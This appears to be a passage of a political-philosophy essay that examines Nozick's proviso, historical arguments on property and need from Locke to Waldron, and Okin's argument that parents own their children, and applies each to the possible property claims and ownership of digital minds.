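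Cohen asks why A's ownership should be compared only with the commons. Perhaps Z could have organised the farm just as well but held back out of regard for A, in which case A is richer only for being more ruthless. Perhaps Z would have run it better, so that under Z's ownership A would have had 115 bushels and Z 65. The proviso still lets A keep the land, although both would have had more if Z had owned it. Or perhaps A knows nothing about farming and pays Z 12 bushels to design the system that raises output. Nozick's proviso then rewards A for claiming the land, while Z gets a wage for making it productive. Cohen adds that counting only bushels ignores Z's having to take orders from A, which is a strange omission for libertarians.

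Cohen also raises the possibility that A and Z owned the land jointly from the start, so that neither could take it without the other's consent. Z could then hold out for far more than 12. Cohen objects that Nozick needs the premise that the world was initially unowned and open for anyone to take, but neither states it nor argues for it.

Cohen acknowledges a problem with his criticism. If people may compare their position with every alternative that is not plainly arbitrary, someone in any economy will have a complaint. Under equal sharing, A could complain of getting 60 instead of 108. Cohen concludes that a defensibly strong proviso would almost certainly condemn every economic system, including socialism, and that we should stop judging economic systems this way. That Z would get 60 under equal sharing is therefore a good reason to doubt that 12 settles Z's claim, but it does not give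 Z a right to 60.

### One owner or the whole system

Even if we compare with unowned resources, we could imagine either that this one thing had stayed unowned or that nobody had ever owned anything. The choice affects what the owner of the last water hole may charge. Suppose a traveller's life is worth 50 on some scale and would have been worth 10 in a world without property. If we imagine that just this hole had stayed unowned, she would have drunk for free, so the owner may charge at most for something he adds, such as a rope and bucket. If we compare with a world without property, he may charge up to 40, because she would still be no worse off than in that world.

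Vallentyne treats the comparison with the single thing as a natural reading of Nozick. Milburn, in *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso*, argues that Nozick meant a comparison with a world without any property. On the single-thing reading, Nozick's long list of the benefits of private property would have no purpose, and it would be hard to explain why his examples are all matters of life and death. Milburn also uses a case from Wuendisch's *Nozick's Proviso* (2013), in which a customer tired of high timber prices claims a forest of her own. Two existing loggers lose income, but she surely owes them nothing. Nozick expressly excluded losses from competition, so this case does not refute a version that compares single things but counts only lost use. Milburn's reading still fits Nozick's text better.

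That reading seems less able to justify any particular person's ownership. In *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, Spafford (2023) imagines a nurse who slips a small metal sphere into a patient's chest during an operation that saves her life. The patient is better off than she would have been without the operation, but that does not excuse the nurse. Similarly, a woman with a peanut allergy may gain a great deal from agriculture in general, but that does not seem to entitle a peanut farmer to enclose the field where she used to walk.

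Spafford's own proviso compares the newcomer's position with a world in which the appropriator never existed, and it assumes that everyone respects the claims the appropriator acquires. It also requires that nobody would be worse off if the owner later waived some of those claims and kept the rest. In Spafford's example, an explorer claims a waterfall, and a hiker arrives who wants to swim there every morning. Her sunscreen would permanently make the only drinking water taste of soap, so a complete ban leaves her better off. But the explorer could permit one swim and forbid all the others, leaving her with soapy water and no more swimming. Because the title would allow this, the explorer does not get it.

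Nearly every title to land or raw materials would allow something similar, so Spafford concludes that practically nobody owns any. On this view, people own their bodies, in a somewhat weaker sense than usual, and nothing else. *Entitlement Theory without Entitlements* considers two views that might follow: that nobody has any claim against anyone else's use of external things, or that people have claims to a fair distribution of their use. Spafford holds the second. The conclusion about ownership depends heavily on the requirement about waiving, which seems severe because it rejects a title for the worst use an owner might make of it. Without that requirement, the proviso would allow a title that benefits everyone, but a single person who loses on balance could still block one.

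Schmidtz's *The Institution of Property* offers a way to answer the example of the nurse. It distinguishes justifying a game from justifying a move in it, and treats an appropriation as a move. An appropriation may look arbitrary by itself and still be legitimate, because the rules permit it and there are good reasons to have those rules. The nurse's act lacks this justification, since no sensible rule of surgery permits nurses to leave spheres in people.

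Schmidtz begins his defense of the rules by claiming that latecomers gain more from appropriation than the first appropriators did. The English settlers who founded Jamestown in 1607 got land for nothing, but the poorest people today can expect to live several decades longer than they did. Enclosure leaves people fewer unowned things to claim but far more things to buy. Schmidtz thinks that if anyone deserved compensation, it would be those who came first.

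Schmidtz adds that a resource held in common does not last. On reefs in the Philippines and Tonga, people took to fishing with bleach, which suffocates the fish and kills the coral. A fisherman who refrains cannot save the reef for his children, because others will still use bleach unless somebody has the right to keep them out. Schmidtz therefore answers the complaint that an appropriator has not left enough and as good by asking, "compared to what?" He argues that when a resource is scarce, the proviso requires people to appropriate it, rather than merely permitting them to.

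This is a strong argument for letting someone exclude others from the reef. It does not establish who that should be, and Schmidtz says he is not trying to settle whether the owner should be a person, a village or a state. A village that closed the reef and shared the catch would also save the coral. In the wheat example, his argument rules out the arrangement that yields 20 bushels but gives no reason to prefer any one of the three that yield 120.

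### People and animals who gain nothing

Schmidtz concedes that some people would rather have remained hunter-gatherers, and that property does them more harm than good. This concession matters more for Nozick's theory than for Schmidtz's, because Nozick's proviso has to hold for each person separately. Milburn argues that a great many wild animals also miss out on the benefits of property.

Milburn accepts, for the sake of argument, that private property has made nearly all human beings better off, but wild birds gain nothing from it. If birds have rights, as Milburn believes, then an owner who harms one leaves it worse off than it would have been without property, and so breaks even the mild version of the proviso. For example, the rising sea threatens the islands of Kiribati in the Pacific. Milburn thinks a human inhabitant has already gained so much from property that she would be owed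 little more than passage to somewhere like Australia. Kiribati's reed warblers have gained nothing, so somebody would have to move every one of them to a place better than its old home, to make up for the distress of the journey. Anyone may provide this compensation, but if nobody does, every holding that contributes to climate change is unjust, including a car that its owner drives regularly.

The argument depends on animals having rights, which most right-libertarians deny. Even if animals have rights, the argument does not carry over easily to digital minds, because a digital mind, unlike the warbler, would not have had a life in a world without property.

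Milburn's discussion of the modern laying hen is much closer to the case of digital minds. Nobody now alive would have been born in a world without property, since history would have gone differently, so it makes no sense to ask how a particular person would have fared there. This is a form of the non-identity problem, which arises when the act that seems to harm someone is also a condition of that person's existence. Milburn suggests comparing each individual with someone sufficiently similar in the other world. For an ordinary person, this is someone with comparable physical, social and mental attributes, and for a border collie it might be a wolf or a dingo. But breeders have made the laying hen produce ten times as many eggs as her nearest wild counterpart, at the cost of brittle bones and other ailments. Milburn concludes that no animal in the other world is similar enough to her, so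 the proviso cannot protect her. She still has basic rights, which her owner could violate by cutting her beak or sending her to slaughter.

A digital mind without a counterpart would also have to rely on basic rights. These might forbid torturing it or rewriting it against its will. They less clearly protect it from being switched off, since the machine's owner can say he is only ceasing to supply electricity.

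### What has a digital mind lost?

On Nozick's principles, a server is more like the researcher's drug than the castaway's island, because it would not exist without its maker. This holds even though losing the server would be as fatal to a program running on it as the sea would be to the castaway. If the maker used silicon and copper that were easy to get, he takes nothing from the mind by refusing to run it. Even a company that bought every server in the world could cite Nozick's view that someone may buy the researcher's whole stock. The mind must show that others appropriated something that would otherwise have been open to it, and this can be judged against at least three baselines.

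The baseline most favourable to owners is **non-existence**. The mind would not exist in a world without property, so we might conclude that no comparison is possible and the proviso does not apply. Or we might set the baseline at zero, in which case the proviso protects only a mind whose life is worse than not existing. An owner would then satisfy it by offering a life barely worth living in return for constant work.

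If applied consistently, however, this baseline also removes the protection of nearly every human being, including the castaway, whose parents would never have met in a world without property. Someone who wants to keep Nozick's verdict about the island needs something like Milburn's counterparts. On that view, a human infant's counterpart is a child born among people who own nothing, and the infant is owed a life at least as good as that child's. Most digital minds have no counterpart, though a digital copy of a particular person's brain might, since there is an obvious human being to compare it with. But it would be odd if a copied mind had a claim and an equally thoughtful mind that engineers had built from scratch had none. The difference is not completely arbitrary, because the proviso is about losses and a mind that could never have eaten acorns has not lost any, although this is true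 of the copy as well.

Another possible baseline is **access to raw matter and energy**, meaning what the free use of unowned land, minerals and sunlight would be worth to newcomers with the abilities and equipment they already have. For a healthy adult human, this might be the 10 bushels of the earlier example. For a mind that rents space on a server, it is nothing. For a mind that owns a processor, some solar panels and a robot that can dig, it could be far more than 10, and anyone who enclosed all the sunny ground would have to make up the loss. This baseline therefore gives the largest claims to the newcomers who are best able to look after themselves. Nozick could accept that, since his proviso was never about need, but human holders could not rely on this baseline to keep the claims of powerful machines small.

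An infant is no better equipped than the mind on the rented server, since a baby alone in a forest soon dies. We could count the care that parents would provide in a world without property, but then we would have to explain why we don't also count an engineer who would provide the digital mind with a machine. The best explanation is probably that, over a whole life, a human can come to live off unowned land without anyone having invented anything, while a digital mind always needs hardware. This gives the infant a baseline above zero, but not a high one.

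The third baseline is **the newcomer's position if this particular owner had not appropriated**. The rest of the economy stays as it is, including everyone else's computers. Suppose a company encloses a sunny plain where anyone could have put solar panels. A mind that someone else creates a year later has to buy power at 5 units an hour, when panels on the open plain would have supplied it for 3. The enclosure leaves it worse off by 2 units an hour. This baseline protects any newcomer who would have used what the owner took, and it treats infants and digital minds alike, because both would have existed whether or not the company took the plain.

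If the company also created the mind, it could argue that without the company there would have been no mind to suffer a loss. Spafford considers the same problem for parents who claim to own their child, and answers that the comparison must keep the benefits the appropriator has already provided, including the child's life. Parents therefore cannot defend their claim by saying that the child would not exist without them, and a company that builds a mind and then encloses the plain cannot use that defence either. If the company enclosed the plain before building the mind, we can follow another of Spafford's suggestions and stipulate that the mind exists in the comparison world. It is less clear whether that world also contains the machine the mind will need tomorrow.

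Existing holders may fear that this baseline would ruin them, and combined with Spafford's requirement about waiving, it would leave them hardly any titles. If we drop that requirement and let owners pay compensation, as Nozick did, the cost is limited. The 792 billion digital minds of the original example could not each have had the whole plain. If it yields a million units of power an hour and they would all have shared it, each has lost about a millionth of a unit an hour. However many newcomers arrive, the company owes them no more in total than the open plain would have been worth to them, and it owes them nothing for the panels it built there.

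## A poor person born where everything is owned

In 1803 the English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus published a much enlarged second edition of his *Essay on the Principle of Population*. Collins's *Malthus and the feast* reprints a paragraph from it about a man born into "a world already possessed". Malthus allowed that the man has a just demand on his parents, and that he can live by his labour if anyone wants it. If he can get a living from neither, Malthus wrote, he has "no claim of right to the smallest portion of food" and "no business to be where he is". Malthus compared the world to a feast with no empty place. If some guests take pity on the man and make room, others hear of it and come asking for the same, until there is no longer enough for anyone.

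The ecologist Garrett Hardin, in The Social Contract's *Feast of Malthus* (1998), describes the outcry that followed. Malthus left the paragraph out of the next four editions but went on denying that the poor had a right to support. He also still proposed that England phase out parish relief, the help that local ratepayers had to give the poor, with a law that no child of a marriage made more than a year after it passed could ever claim relief. The law would have denied relief to newcomers without taking it from anyone already alive.

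Malthus gave two reasons for turning the poor man away: other people already own the world, and feeding everyone who asks would turn plenty into scarcity. Only the first is a historical defence of property. The second is a prediction, which would be wrong if there were enough for everyone and more plausible if claimants could be copied as quickly as software.

### Locke on charity, and the right of necessity

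Earlier defenders of private property had mostly been kinder to the latecomer. Locke began his chapter on property with the claim that men, "being once born, have a right to their preservation", and so to meat and drink. Section 42 of his *First Treatise* explains how this right applies when other people own the food. Filmer had derived Adam's power over mankind from his ownership of the earth. Locke replied that even a man who owned everything had no right to use hunger to make others obey him, because God has given the needy man "a Right to the Surplusage" of his brother's goods. Just as justice gives each man a title to what he has honestly produced or inherited, Locke argued, "Charity gives every Man a Title to so much out of another's Plenty" as will keep him from extreme want, if he has no other means to live. He compared an owner who withholds relief to make someone his vassal to a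 man who holds a dagger to a weaker man's throat and offers him death or slavery.

Locke gives the needy a title only to surplus goods, and only to as much of them as prevents extreme want. Scholars disagree about whether the needy can enforce it. Locke called it a sin to refuse relief, and he did not say in this section that a hungry man may take what he needs or that a magistrate may collect it for him. But he used the word "title" for the claims of both justice and charity. His harsh 1697 proposals for reforming the poor law included whipping children caught begging, but he also wanted to fine any parish where someone died for lack of the relief due to them. He evidently thought the law could enforce at least some of this duty.

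Locke's argument that people could gather acorns without mankind's consent supports the same conclusion. It assumes, as an essay in a Liberty Fund forum (2013) explains, that morality could not require people to starve. Someone born where everything is owned needs an owner's consent to eat. If the threat of starvation overrides the need for all mankind's consent, it seems it should also override the need for a landlord's. The landlord can object that he worked for his corn, whereas mankind did nothing to produce the acorns. That seems a good reason for the hungry man to repay him later, but not for the man to starve.

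Grotius had argued for such a right in 1625. He held that in extreme necessity people regain the old right to use things as though they had remained common. On a ship that is running out of food, for example, everyone must put their private stores into the common stock. A person in need must first try every other way out, including an appeal to the owner and to a magistrate. He may not take from an owner who is in equal need, and he must make restitution if he can. Grotius based this right on what the people who first divided the world must have intended, rather than on the owner's duty of charity. He argued that they must have meant to depart as little as possible from natural fairness, so they must have left an exception for desperate cases.

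This is a historical argument. Grotius's exception is part of the title from the beginning, so heirs and buyers acquire their property subject to it, as with the limit Nozick later placed on the owner of an island where a castaway lands. But the argument relies on an original agreement, which Filmer had shown to be a weak foundation.

The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf kept most of the right but rejected this explanation, because if common use revived whenever anyone was desperate, an idle man who had ruined himself could seize what a hard worker had stored. He held that owners have a duty of humanity to help, which ordinarily nobody can enforce. Extreme need makes the duty enforceable if it is not the person's own fault, and the person in need may then take what the owner refuses to give. Because this right rests on the taker's need and innocence, it would hold even against an owner whose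 title was perfect, and Pufendorf did not need to suppose anything about how the world was first divided.

### Paine's fifteen pounds and Spencer's trespassers

The right of necessity might keep someone alive for a week, but Thomas Paine, the English-born pamphleteer of the American and French revolutions, wanted to pay people for the loss of their share in the land. In *Agrarian Justice*, published in 1797, he argued that nobody born after civilisation began should be worse off than if they had been born before it, and he thought many of Europe's poor lived worse than the Indians of North America. He held that the uncultivated earth was "the common property of the human race", so a farmer owns the improvements he makes but owes the community a ground-rent for the land.

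Paine proposed to collect this rent by taxing estates when their owners died, at 10% for close heirs and more for distant ones. Everyone would receive £15 on turning 21, as partial compensation for the "natural inheritance" that private ownership of land had taken away, and £10 a year for life from the age of 50. He estimated that in England the tax would raise about £5.67 million a year. Of this, £4 million would pay for pensions for 400,000 older people, £1.5 million would pay for grants to 100,000 young adults, and the remainder would support people who were blind or lame. Rich and poor alike could claim the payments, since Paine considered them a right and not charity.

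Paine's two principles lead to different payments. The first, that nobody should be worse off than before civilisation, is close to Nozick's proviso, and under it a labourer who already lives better than any hunter is owed nothing. Under the ground-rent principle, that labourer is owed the full £15, because he owns a share of the land whether or not enclosure has hurt him. Both principles are historical, since they compensate for something that owners took. A follower of Nozick could reject the ground-rent principle but would still have to accept the first. If Paine was right about how the European poor lived in 1797, property in Europe then violated even Nozick's weak proviso.

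In *Social Statics* (1851), the English philosopher Herbert Spencer went further than Paine. *Homelessness and the Issue of Freedom* (Waldron, 1991) quotes his argument that if one part of the earth's surface may justly become an individual's exclusive property, then so may the other parts, and eventually the whole. Everyone without land would then be a trespasser, living on the earth "by sufferance only", and the owners could rightfully expel them from the planet. Spencer found this absurd. He concluded that nobody may own land privately, and wanted the nation to be the landlord.

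The argument has a gap, because it may be just for someone to own any one field but unjust for a few people to own all of them. Similarly, anyone may take a chair in a waiting room, but no one may take every chair. A proviso on appropriation sets this kind of limit. The absurd result therefore shows that landowners' titles must be conditional, not that they cannot exist.

Spencer later retreated from this position and dropped the chapter on land from the 1892 edition of *Social Statics*. In *Justice* (1891) he still held that the community had an ultimate right to the land, but he argued that it would have to compensate owners for centuries of improvements and would lose by doing so. He also suggested that the landless had already received, through poor relief, about as much as the land was worth in its wild state. Neither argument answers his earlier point that the owners of the whole earth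 could tell everyone else to leave it.

### Somewhere to be

Waldron gives the modern version of that point. Everything a person does has to happen somewhere, and property rules determine who may be where. A homeless person has no private place to be unless an owner lets him stay. If all land were private, as the libertarian Murray Rothbard recommended even for streets and roads, he would be trespassing wherever he went without an owner's permission. Since he would not be free to be anywhere, he would not be free to do anything. Only public streets, parks and shelters prevent this, and Waldron remarks that the homeless are free "only to the extent that our society is communist". Yet many cities forbid people to sleep, cook or wash in public, on the assumption that they can do these things at home.

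Libertarians usually understand freedom as the absence of forcible interference, and Waldron uses the word in the same sense. So they cannot easily object that the homeless are free to enter a house and merely lack the means. A homeless man can climb a wall, but somebody will drag him away. Even if his poverty is nobody's fault, removing him is still a deliberate act.

A more promising reply is that entering other people's property is wrong, and that preventing a wrong does not make anyone less free. Waldron answers that this builds the owner's title into the definition of freedom. A libertarian who accepts the definition can no longer defend property as a protection of freedom, because he would have to know who owns what before he could say who is free. This is a serious problem for anyone who values property for the sake of liberty, but less so for a theorist who derives titles from labour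 or first possession without mentioning freedom.

Waldron's argument supports a right to be somewhere and to do there what a body needs to do, but not a right to a house or an income. Wells (2022) argues in *Homelessness and Freedom* that Waldron's account demands too little for homeless people, especially in rich countries, and that an account based on autonomy can avoid or answer this complaint.

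The philosopher Fabian Wendt asks for more from within libertarianism. What he calls moderate libertarianism includes a sufficiency proviso, under which a system of private property is just only if it ensures that everyone has enough resources to pursue projects (Wendt 2017). He argues that people should own themselves and their things because they pursue projects and need secure control of something to do so. A property system that left some people with nothing would defeat its purpose for them. Wendt leaves open which institutions should meet the proviso. A guaranteed basic income is one candidate, but he thinks someone could also try to show that a society without a state would satisfy it.

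*The Tenuous Foundations of the Sufficiency Proviso* argues that Wendt's case fails, and in a later rejoinder Rodgers calls the argument "either question-begging or unsurprising". The criticism has some force. A fence can protect my projects by keeping you out, but it does not follow that you must supply me with a field. To establish that duty, Wendt needs something like the premise that we may require people to respect a property system only if it leaves room for their own projects. That premise is plausible, but a strict libertarian does not accept it. An egalitarian will ask why concern for everyone's projects requires only that each person have enough, rather than an equal share.

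### Charity, growth and the spare kidney

Strict libertarians hold, in Cohen's summary of a view he opposed, that the state may force people not to harm others but never to help them. Perhaps the best argument for this view is about the body. A healthy person can spare a kidney, and someone with kidney failure may die without it. Hardly anyone thinks that the patient, or a government acting for him, may take it. But if extreme need gave people a title to what others can spare, it would give the patient a title to the kidney. Nozick extended the argument to work, comparing a tax on earnings to forced labour.

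The kidney analogy shows that need alone does not create an enforceable claim. But the patient was never free to use the other person's kidney, whereas the hungry man would be free to pick the fruit if no one owned it. By staying out of the orchard, he complies with a duty that exists for the owner's benefit, and he can reasonably ask what he receives in return. The analogy therefore supports strict ownership of bodies, but it gives only some support to strict ownership of earnings and very little to strict ownership of land and minerals.

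A strict libertarian can also call it monstrous to refuse a starving man food without agreeing that anyone may force the owner to provide it. Waldron notes that private help keeps many Americans without homes off the streets, because relatives and friends take them in, but that this arrangement can end at the first family crisis. It also leaves the guest dependent on the host's goodwill, so charity that nobody may enforce does not protect the poor from Locke's owner with his metaphorical dagger.

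The argument from economic growth is stronger. According to *Global Economic Inequality*, a chapter of the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, average yearly income per person rose from about €900 in 1800 to nearly €14,000 in 2025, measured in 2025 prices, while the world's population grew from one billion to more than eight. Malthus's second reason for turning the man away was therefore wrong about the next two centuries, since billions of newcomers arrived and average income still rose. The poorest half of humanity's share of world income fell from about 14% in 1820 to about 8% now, but total income grew so much that this half's average income is roughly nine times what it was. A libertarian can argue that no relief scheme Malthus's contemporaries could have devised would have done as much for the poor, and that one generous enough to discourage investment might have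 deprived them of most of that gain.

That is a good argument for secure property but a much weaker one against a minimum, because many of the countries that grew rich built up public schools, pensions and poor relief at the same time. In the World Inequality Lab's *Executive Summary*, taxes and transfers reduce income gaps by more than 30% in Europe and in North America and Oceania, which are among the world's richest regions. A ninefold rise in average income can still leave someone with no land, job or relatives without food.

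### Who owns what the defence protects

Most of humanity owns very little, which complicates the claim, sometimes made, that defending existing holdings against digital minds means defending humanity. The poorest half, about 2.8 billion adults, holds 2% of the world's private wealth, while the richest tenth holds three-quarters. Bloomberg's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) puts the average holding in the poorest half at about €6,500 and reports that fewer than 60,000 multimillionaires together own three times as much as that entire half.

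We can use these shares to work out who would lose if humans and digital minds divided all wealth equally. In the table, we set the average human holding at 100, assume that total wealth stays the same, and apply the figures for adults to the whole population.

| Group of humans | Share of wealth | Average holding | Digital minds per human at which the average member starts to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
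| Poorest half | 2% | 4 | 24 |
| Middle 40% | about 23% | about 58 | about 0.7 |
| Richest tenth | 75% | 750 | loses even with none |

The average member of the poorest half would gain from equal division unless digital minds outnumbered humans by more than 24 to one. In the original example of 8 billion humans and 792 billion digital minds, a ratio of 99 to one, that person's holding would fall from about €6,500 to about €1,600. Protecting existing titles would prevent this loss, but about three-quarters of the protected wealth would belong to the richest tenth.

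Poor people live mainly by their work, and digital minds could threaten their wages far more than their possessions. A historical theory does not protect those wages, because nobody owns a job in the way they own a house, and Nozick's proviso does not count losses from competition. Malthus's paragraph is about a man whose labour society does not want. If software did most work more cheaply than people can, a large part of humanity could be in his position. An argument that denied digital minds any claim based on need would also deny one to these people.

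### From a hungry human to a digital mind in need

If need never gives anyone an enforceable claim, existing owners owe nothing to digital minds, but they also owe nothing to a starving human. If extreme need does give a human such a claim, then a digital mind of equal moral status that is about to lose its electricity seems to have one too.

Waldron's and Wendt's arguments extend to digital minds most easily. A program has to run somewhere, just as a person has to stand somewhere, and software has almost no equivalent of a public street or park. A digital mind without its own machine would therefore literally exist "by sufferance only". Waldron's argument might then require publicly owned machines on which any mind could run, however slowly. Wendt's proviso would cover any digital mind able to form projects, since he bases it on that ability and not on having a human body.

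A digital mind may need different things from a poor person. A person who gets no food dies, but a digital mind might resume years later without noticing the gap if someone saves a copy before its machine stops. It would then urgently need storage, which costs less than running, but storage would be worth little to it if nobody ever planned to start it again.

The older conditions on the right of necessity limit what owners could lose. Locke's needy man may claim only from surplus, and Grotius's may not take from an owner in equal need, so neither right could leave a human owner destitute. But enough claimants could still take everything above that point. Suppose each of the 8 billion humans holds 100 units and needs 10 to live decently. Their total surplus is then 720 billion units, and 792 billion digital minds would use it up if each needed just over 0.9 of a unit. How likely this is depends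 on how little such minds need to live. Either way, Malthus's worry about growing numbers of claimants is much more serious for minds that can be copied than it was for English labourers.

Holders might try to limit the minimum to humans. If their only reason is that humans are human, they are relying on a principle of favouring their own kind, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that human and digital minds have equal moral status. Nor is this a historical argument, because it doesn't concern how anyone acquired anything.

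There is a historical version, however. Locke thought God gave the earth to mankind in common, and Paine called the uncultivated earth the property of the human race. On either view, a poor human is a co-heir who has not received a share of the estate, while a digital mind is not an heir. This would explain why only the human has a claim. But co-heirs can demand their share of the land's value, not merely enough to keep them alive, so the holder would avoid the digital minds' claims by accepting a large debt to the poorer half of humanity. Someone who does not believe in the divine gift also has to explain why the earth came to belong to the whole species rather than to the particular people who first used each place. And it is unclear whether a digital copy of a human brain would count as an heir.

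Property holders might instead **limit the minimum to members of a society**. A strict libertarian can accept this if the society is a mutual insurance club that owes its members what they signed up for. Members' claims then rest entirely on a past agreement, as a historical theory requires, but a destitute person who never joined gets nothing. States usually give membership at birth, without asking for agreement. English poor law also tied relief to membership, at the level of the parish. From 1662, parishes could remove poor newcomers who had no legal settlement there, so a hungry person's claim depended on which parish he belonged to.

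To justify treating members and outsiders unequally, a state needs a principle about what people in a shared scheme owe one another. If that principle is reciprocity, a digital mind that worked in the economy and paid taxes would have a better claim than many humans abroad. Reciprocity would also leave most of the world's poor with little support. The World Inequality Lab estimates that average wealth in North America and Oceania is more than sixteen times that in Sub-Saharan Africa, so a minimum funded within each society would be smallest where the most people need it. Outsiders must still respect the members' property, so Spencer's problem of the trespasser still applies to them.

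A rule excluding beings whom someone created deliberately would, taken literally, deny relief to planned children and give it to accidental ones, which nobody wants. The sensible idea behind the rule is that whoever brings a needy being into the world should pay for its support. Drysdale, in *The Life and Writings of Thomas R. Malthus*, quotes John Stuart Mill, who was willing to grant that "Every one has a right to live" but denied that anyone has a right to produce children for other people to support.

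This restriction is historical, since it depends on who did what, but it relies on a principle of responsibility for creating someone, which is separate from Nozick's principles of acquisition and transfer. It also settles only who should pay first. If a company that made a thousand digital minds goes bankrupt, or a child's parents die penniless, those responsible can no longer pay. Malthus thought the child then had no right to be fed by anyone else, although it had no say in being born. If we reject his view, we have to accept that the child's need gives it a claim on owners who neither created it nor took anything from it. We then need a further reason to deny the thousand minds the same claim.

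## The newborn child

A newborn baby has not worked on anything, bought anything or received a gift, so under Nozick's principles of acquisition and transfer it owns nothing except, perhaps, itself. Nobody has stolen from it either, so it has no claim under his principle of rectification. Yet almost everybody believes that nobody may own a baby and that somebody must feed it. A defender of historical titles has to explain these two beliefs or give them up, and either choice will also affect what the defender can say about a digital mind when someone first runs it.

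People who believe that nobody owns a child and that someone must feed it need a separate argument for each belief. Some slave codes required masters to feed the people they owned, and some libertarians hold that nobody owns a child and nobody has to feed it.

### Okin's argument that mothers own their children

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin raised the problem of ownership in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). Her target was Nozick, and her argument, which Andersson (2007), in *An Alleged Contradiction in Nozick's Entitlement Theory*, quotes and reconstructs, runs roughly as follows:

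1. Every person owns her own body, abilities and labour.
2. Whoever makes something by her own labour, from materials she owns, owns the result.
3. A woman makes a baby from her own body and the food she eats, together with sperm that someone has given or sold to her.
4. So a mother owns her baby.
5. Nobody owns himself while someone else owns him.
6. Every person was once such a baby, so nobody begins life as a self-owner, contrary to step 1.

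The Lockean proviso does not block a mother's title to her child, so the usual difficulties about labour and land do not arise. A farmer encloses ground that other people could have used, but a pregnant woman leaves nobody else short, because she uses up only what Okin calls "a minute quantity of abundantly available and otherwise useless resources".

Andersson denies that Okin has found a contradiction. Nozick connected rights with the capacity to shape one's life by an overall plan, and a baby lacks that capacity. A follower of Nozick could therefore say that mothers own their children until the children develop it and become self-owners. Andersson calls this position consistent but morally repugnant. But Andersson also strengthens Okin's argument. Usually both parents produce the child, so they would own it jointly, and their title might last for the child's whole life, just as someone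 who owns a calf owns the cow it becomes. Nobody alive would then be a self-owner, and Wilt Chamberlain's $250,000 would belong to whoever owned him.

Step 3 applies even more easily to a digital mind, because a company owns the computers, pays the engineers and buys the electricity. If step 2 has no exceptions, the company owns the mind, and the mind has no claims against existing holders because it is one of their holdings.

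### Must makers understand what they make?

Locke faced an earlier version of this problem, because Filmer had based a father's absolute power on his begetting his children. Locke replied that parents do not make their children in the sense that would give them this power. He asked how a man who does not know what his own life consists in could be thought to give life to another, and whether any man could say he had formed the parts of his child's body. In Locke's view, God makes children and parents look after them.

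*A Critique of Nozick's Comments on Parental Obligations and Children's Rights* (Desyllas, 2025) quotes at length Nozick's discussion of this reply in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. If makers must understand the whole process to own what they make, people who plant and water seeds on their own land do not own the trees. If God's part in making children prevents parents from owning them, his part in making plants and animals should also prevent farmers from owning those. And Locke could not say that human beings by nature cannot be owned, because he thought God owned them.

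Nozick listed four ways to resist the conclusion that parents own their children. One could argue that something about persons prevents anyone from owning them, that making a child does not confer ownership, that some special reason excludes parents from ownership, or that parents do not really make their children. He thought the last two unpromising and left the others for someone else to develop.

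In *Creation and Authority*, Franklin-Hall (2012) argues that Nozick misread Locke. On this reading, Locke distinguishes creating a thing from producing it. God creates a thing by giving it its nature, and so decides what it is for, while a human producer only rearranges things whose natures are already fixed. Filmer had claimed God's kind of authority for fathers, and Locke answered that fathers do not have it. But people can own things without having that authority over them, as farmers own their wheat. Parents cannot own their children because of a separate principle, that rational beings are equals and were not "made for one another's uses".

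Engineers who could design the nature of a rational being would be a problem for Locke's claim that human makers lack God's authority. Franklin-Hall asks in a note whether such people, using bioengineering or artificial intelligence, would have a creator's rights over what they made. Locke conceded that anyone who really gave life to what had no being "might indeed have some pretense to destroy his own workmanship". Locke could reply that engineers are God's workmanship too, so whatever they make also belongs to God. But then, as Franklin-Hall points out, he would hardly have needed his argument about what parents don't understand.

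The test of understanding gives results for digital minds that are hard to believe, because it makes a mind's freedom depend on what others know. Engineers train today's large AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and they can explain only part of what happens inside. If a mind made this way were free because its makers did not understand it, an identical mind whose makers understood every part would be their property. The first mind could also lose its freedom if a scientist published a better account of how it works.

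Locke's principle of equality applies better to digital minds. He wrote that a monkey with enough reason to understand general ideas would be subject to the moral law and, in that sense, a man. He could say the same of a digital mind that reasoned as well as people do, no matter how well its engineers understood it.

### Genes that nobody made

The left-libertarian philosopher Hillel Steiner accepts that parents make their children by labour, but he does not want to solve the problem by simply declaring that all people own themselves. If the labour of pregnancy and upbringing gives a parent no rights, he argues, a critic can say that no other labour gives anyone rights either. The declaration also fails to explain why a father, rather than his three-year-old son, should pay for the damage the boy does.

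In *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, Steiner (2009) counts the genetic information from which every child develops as a natural resource, because no person made it. It was passed down from creatures that were neither persons nor products of anyone's labour. Parents use this resource when they conceive a child, so their rights over the child are subject to whatever rule governs natural resources. Steiner suggests that under this rule their rights expire when the child becomes a moral agent. He would also tax parents on the value of the genes and pay the money into a global fund that everyone shares equally.

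But a table also contains something nobody made, and Steiner would charge the carpenter for the value of the timber but let him keep the table permanently. The natural ingredient therefore cannot explain why the child becomes free at eighteen while the carpenter keeps the table. To explain the difference, Steiner needs the premise that an owner cannot also be someone's property. He treats this premise as a conceptual truth, and it would protect the child whatever the child was made from.

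Steiner's argument about genes does little to show that most digital minds would be free. A digital copy of a human brain would owe its structure partly to inherited genes, but a mind trained on text would owe its abilities largely to what people had written. If that gave the writers any claim, it would make them part-owners of the mind rather than make the mind free. The metals and energy in its computer are natural resources, but so are those in ordinary appliances, which people can own. Steiner has adapted his argument to synthetic genetic information, according to a note in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Left-Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, but a mind with no genes would still need a different argument.

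### Persons as an exception to ownership by makers

A simpler reply is that making gives people ownership of things but never of persons. Andersson quotes the philosopher A. John Simmons, who observes that a doctor does not come to own an accident victim by labouring to save him, nor does a slaver come to own someone by labouring to capture him. Simmons thinks parents do not own their children either, because a child is born free.

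Okin answered that babies do not yet have the properties that give adults rights. Andersson replies that babies are potential moral subjects, and that this potential is enough. The philosopher Michael Tooley had objected that "potential" is too vague to matter morally, since with enough technology somebody might turn a random heap of matter into a person. Andersson therefore counts only beings whose own internal programme mainly determines their development towards autonomy. This excludes the heap, but it gives rights to a human embryo from conception, which many people will not accept. It may also include machines. Dean Stretton imagined a computer that would become self-aware if it received certain materials and nobody interfered, and Andersson sees no reason to deny that such a machine could have rights. On this view, a company that stopped training a digital mind halfway might be killing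 someone.

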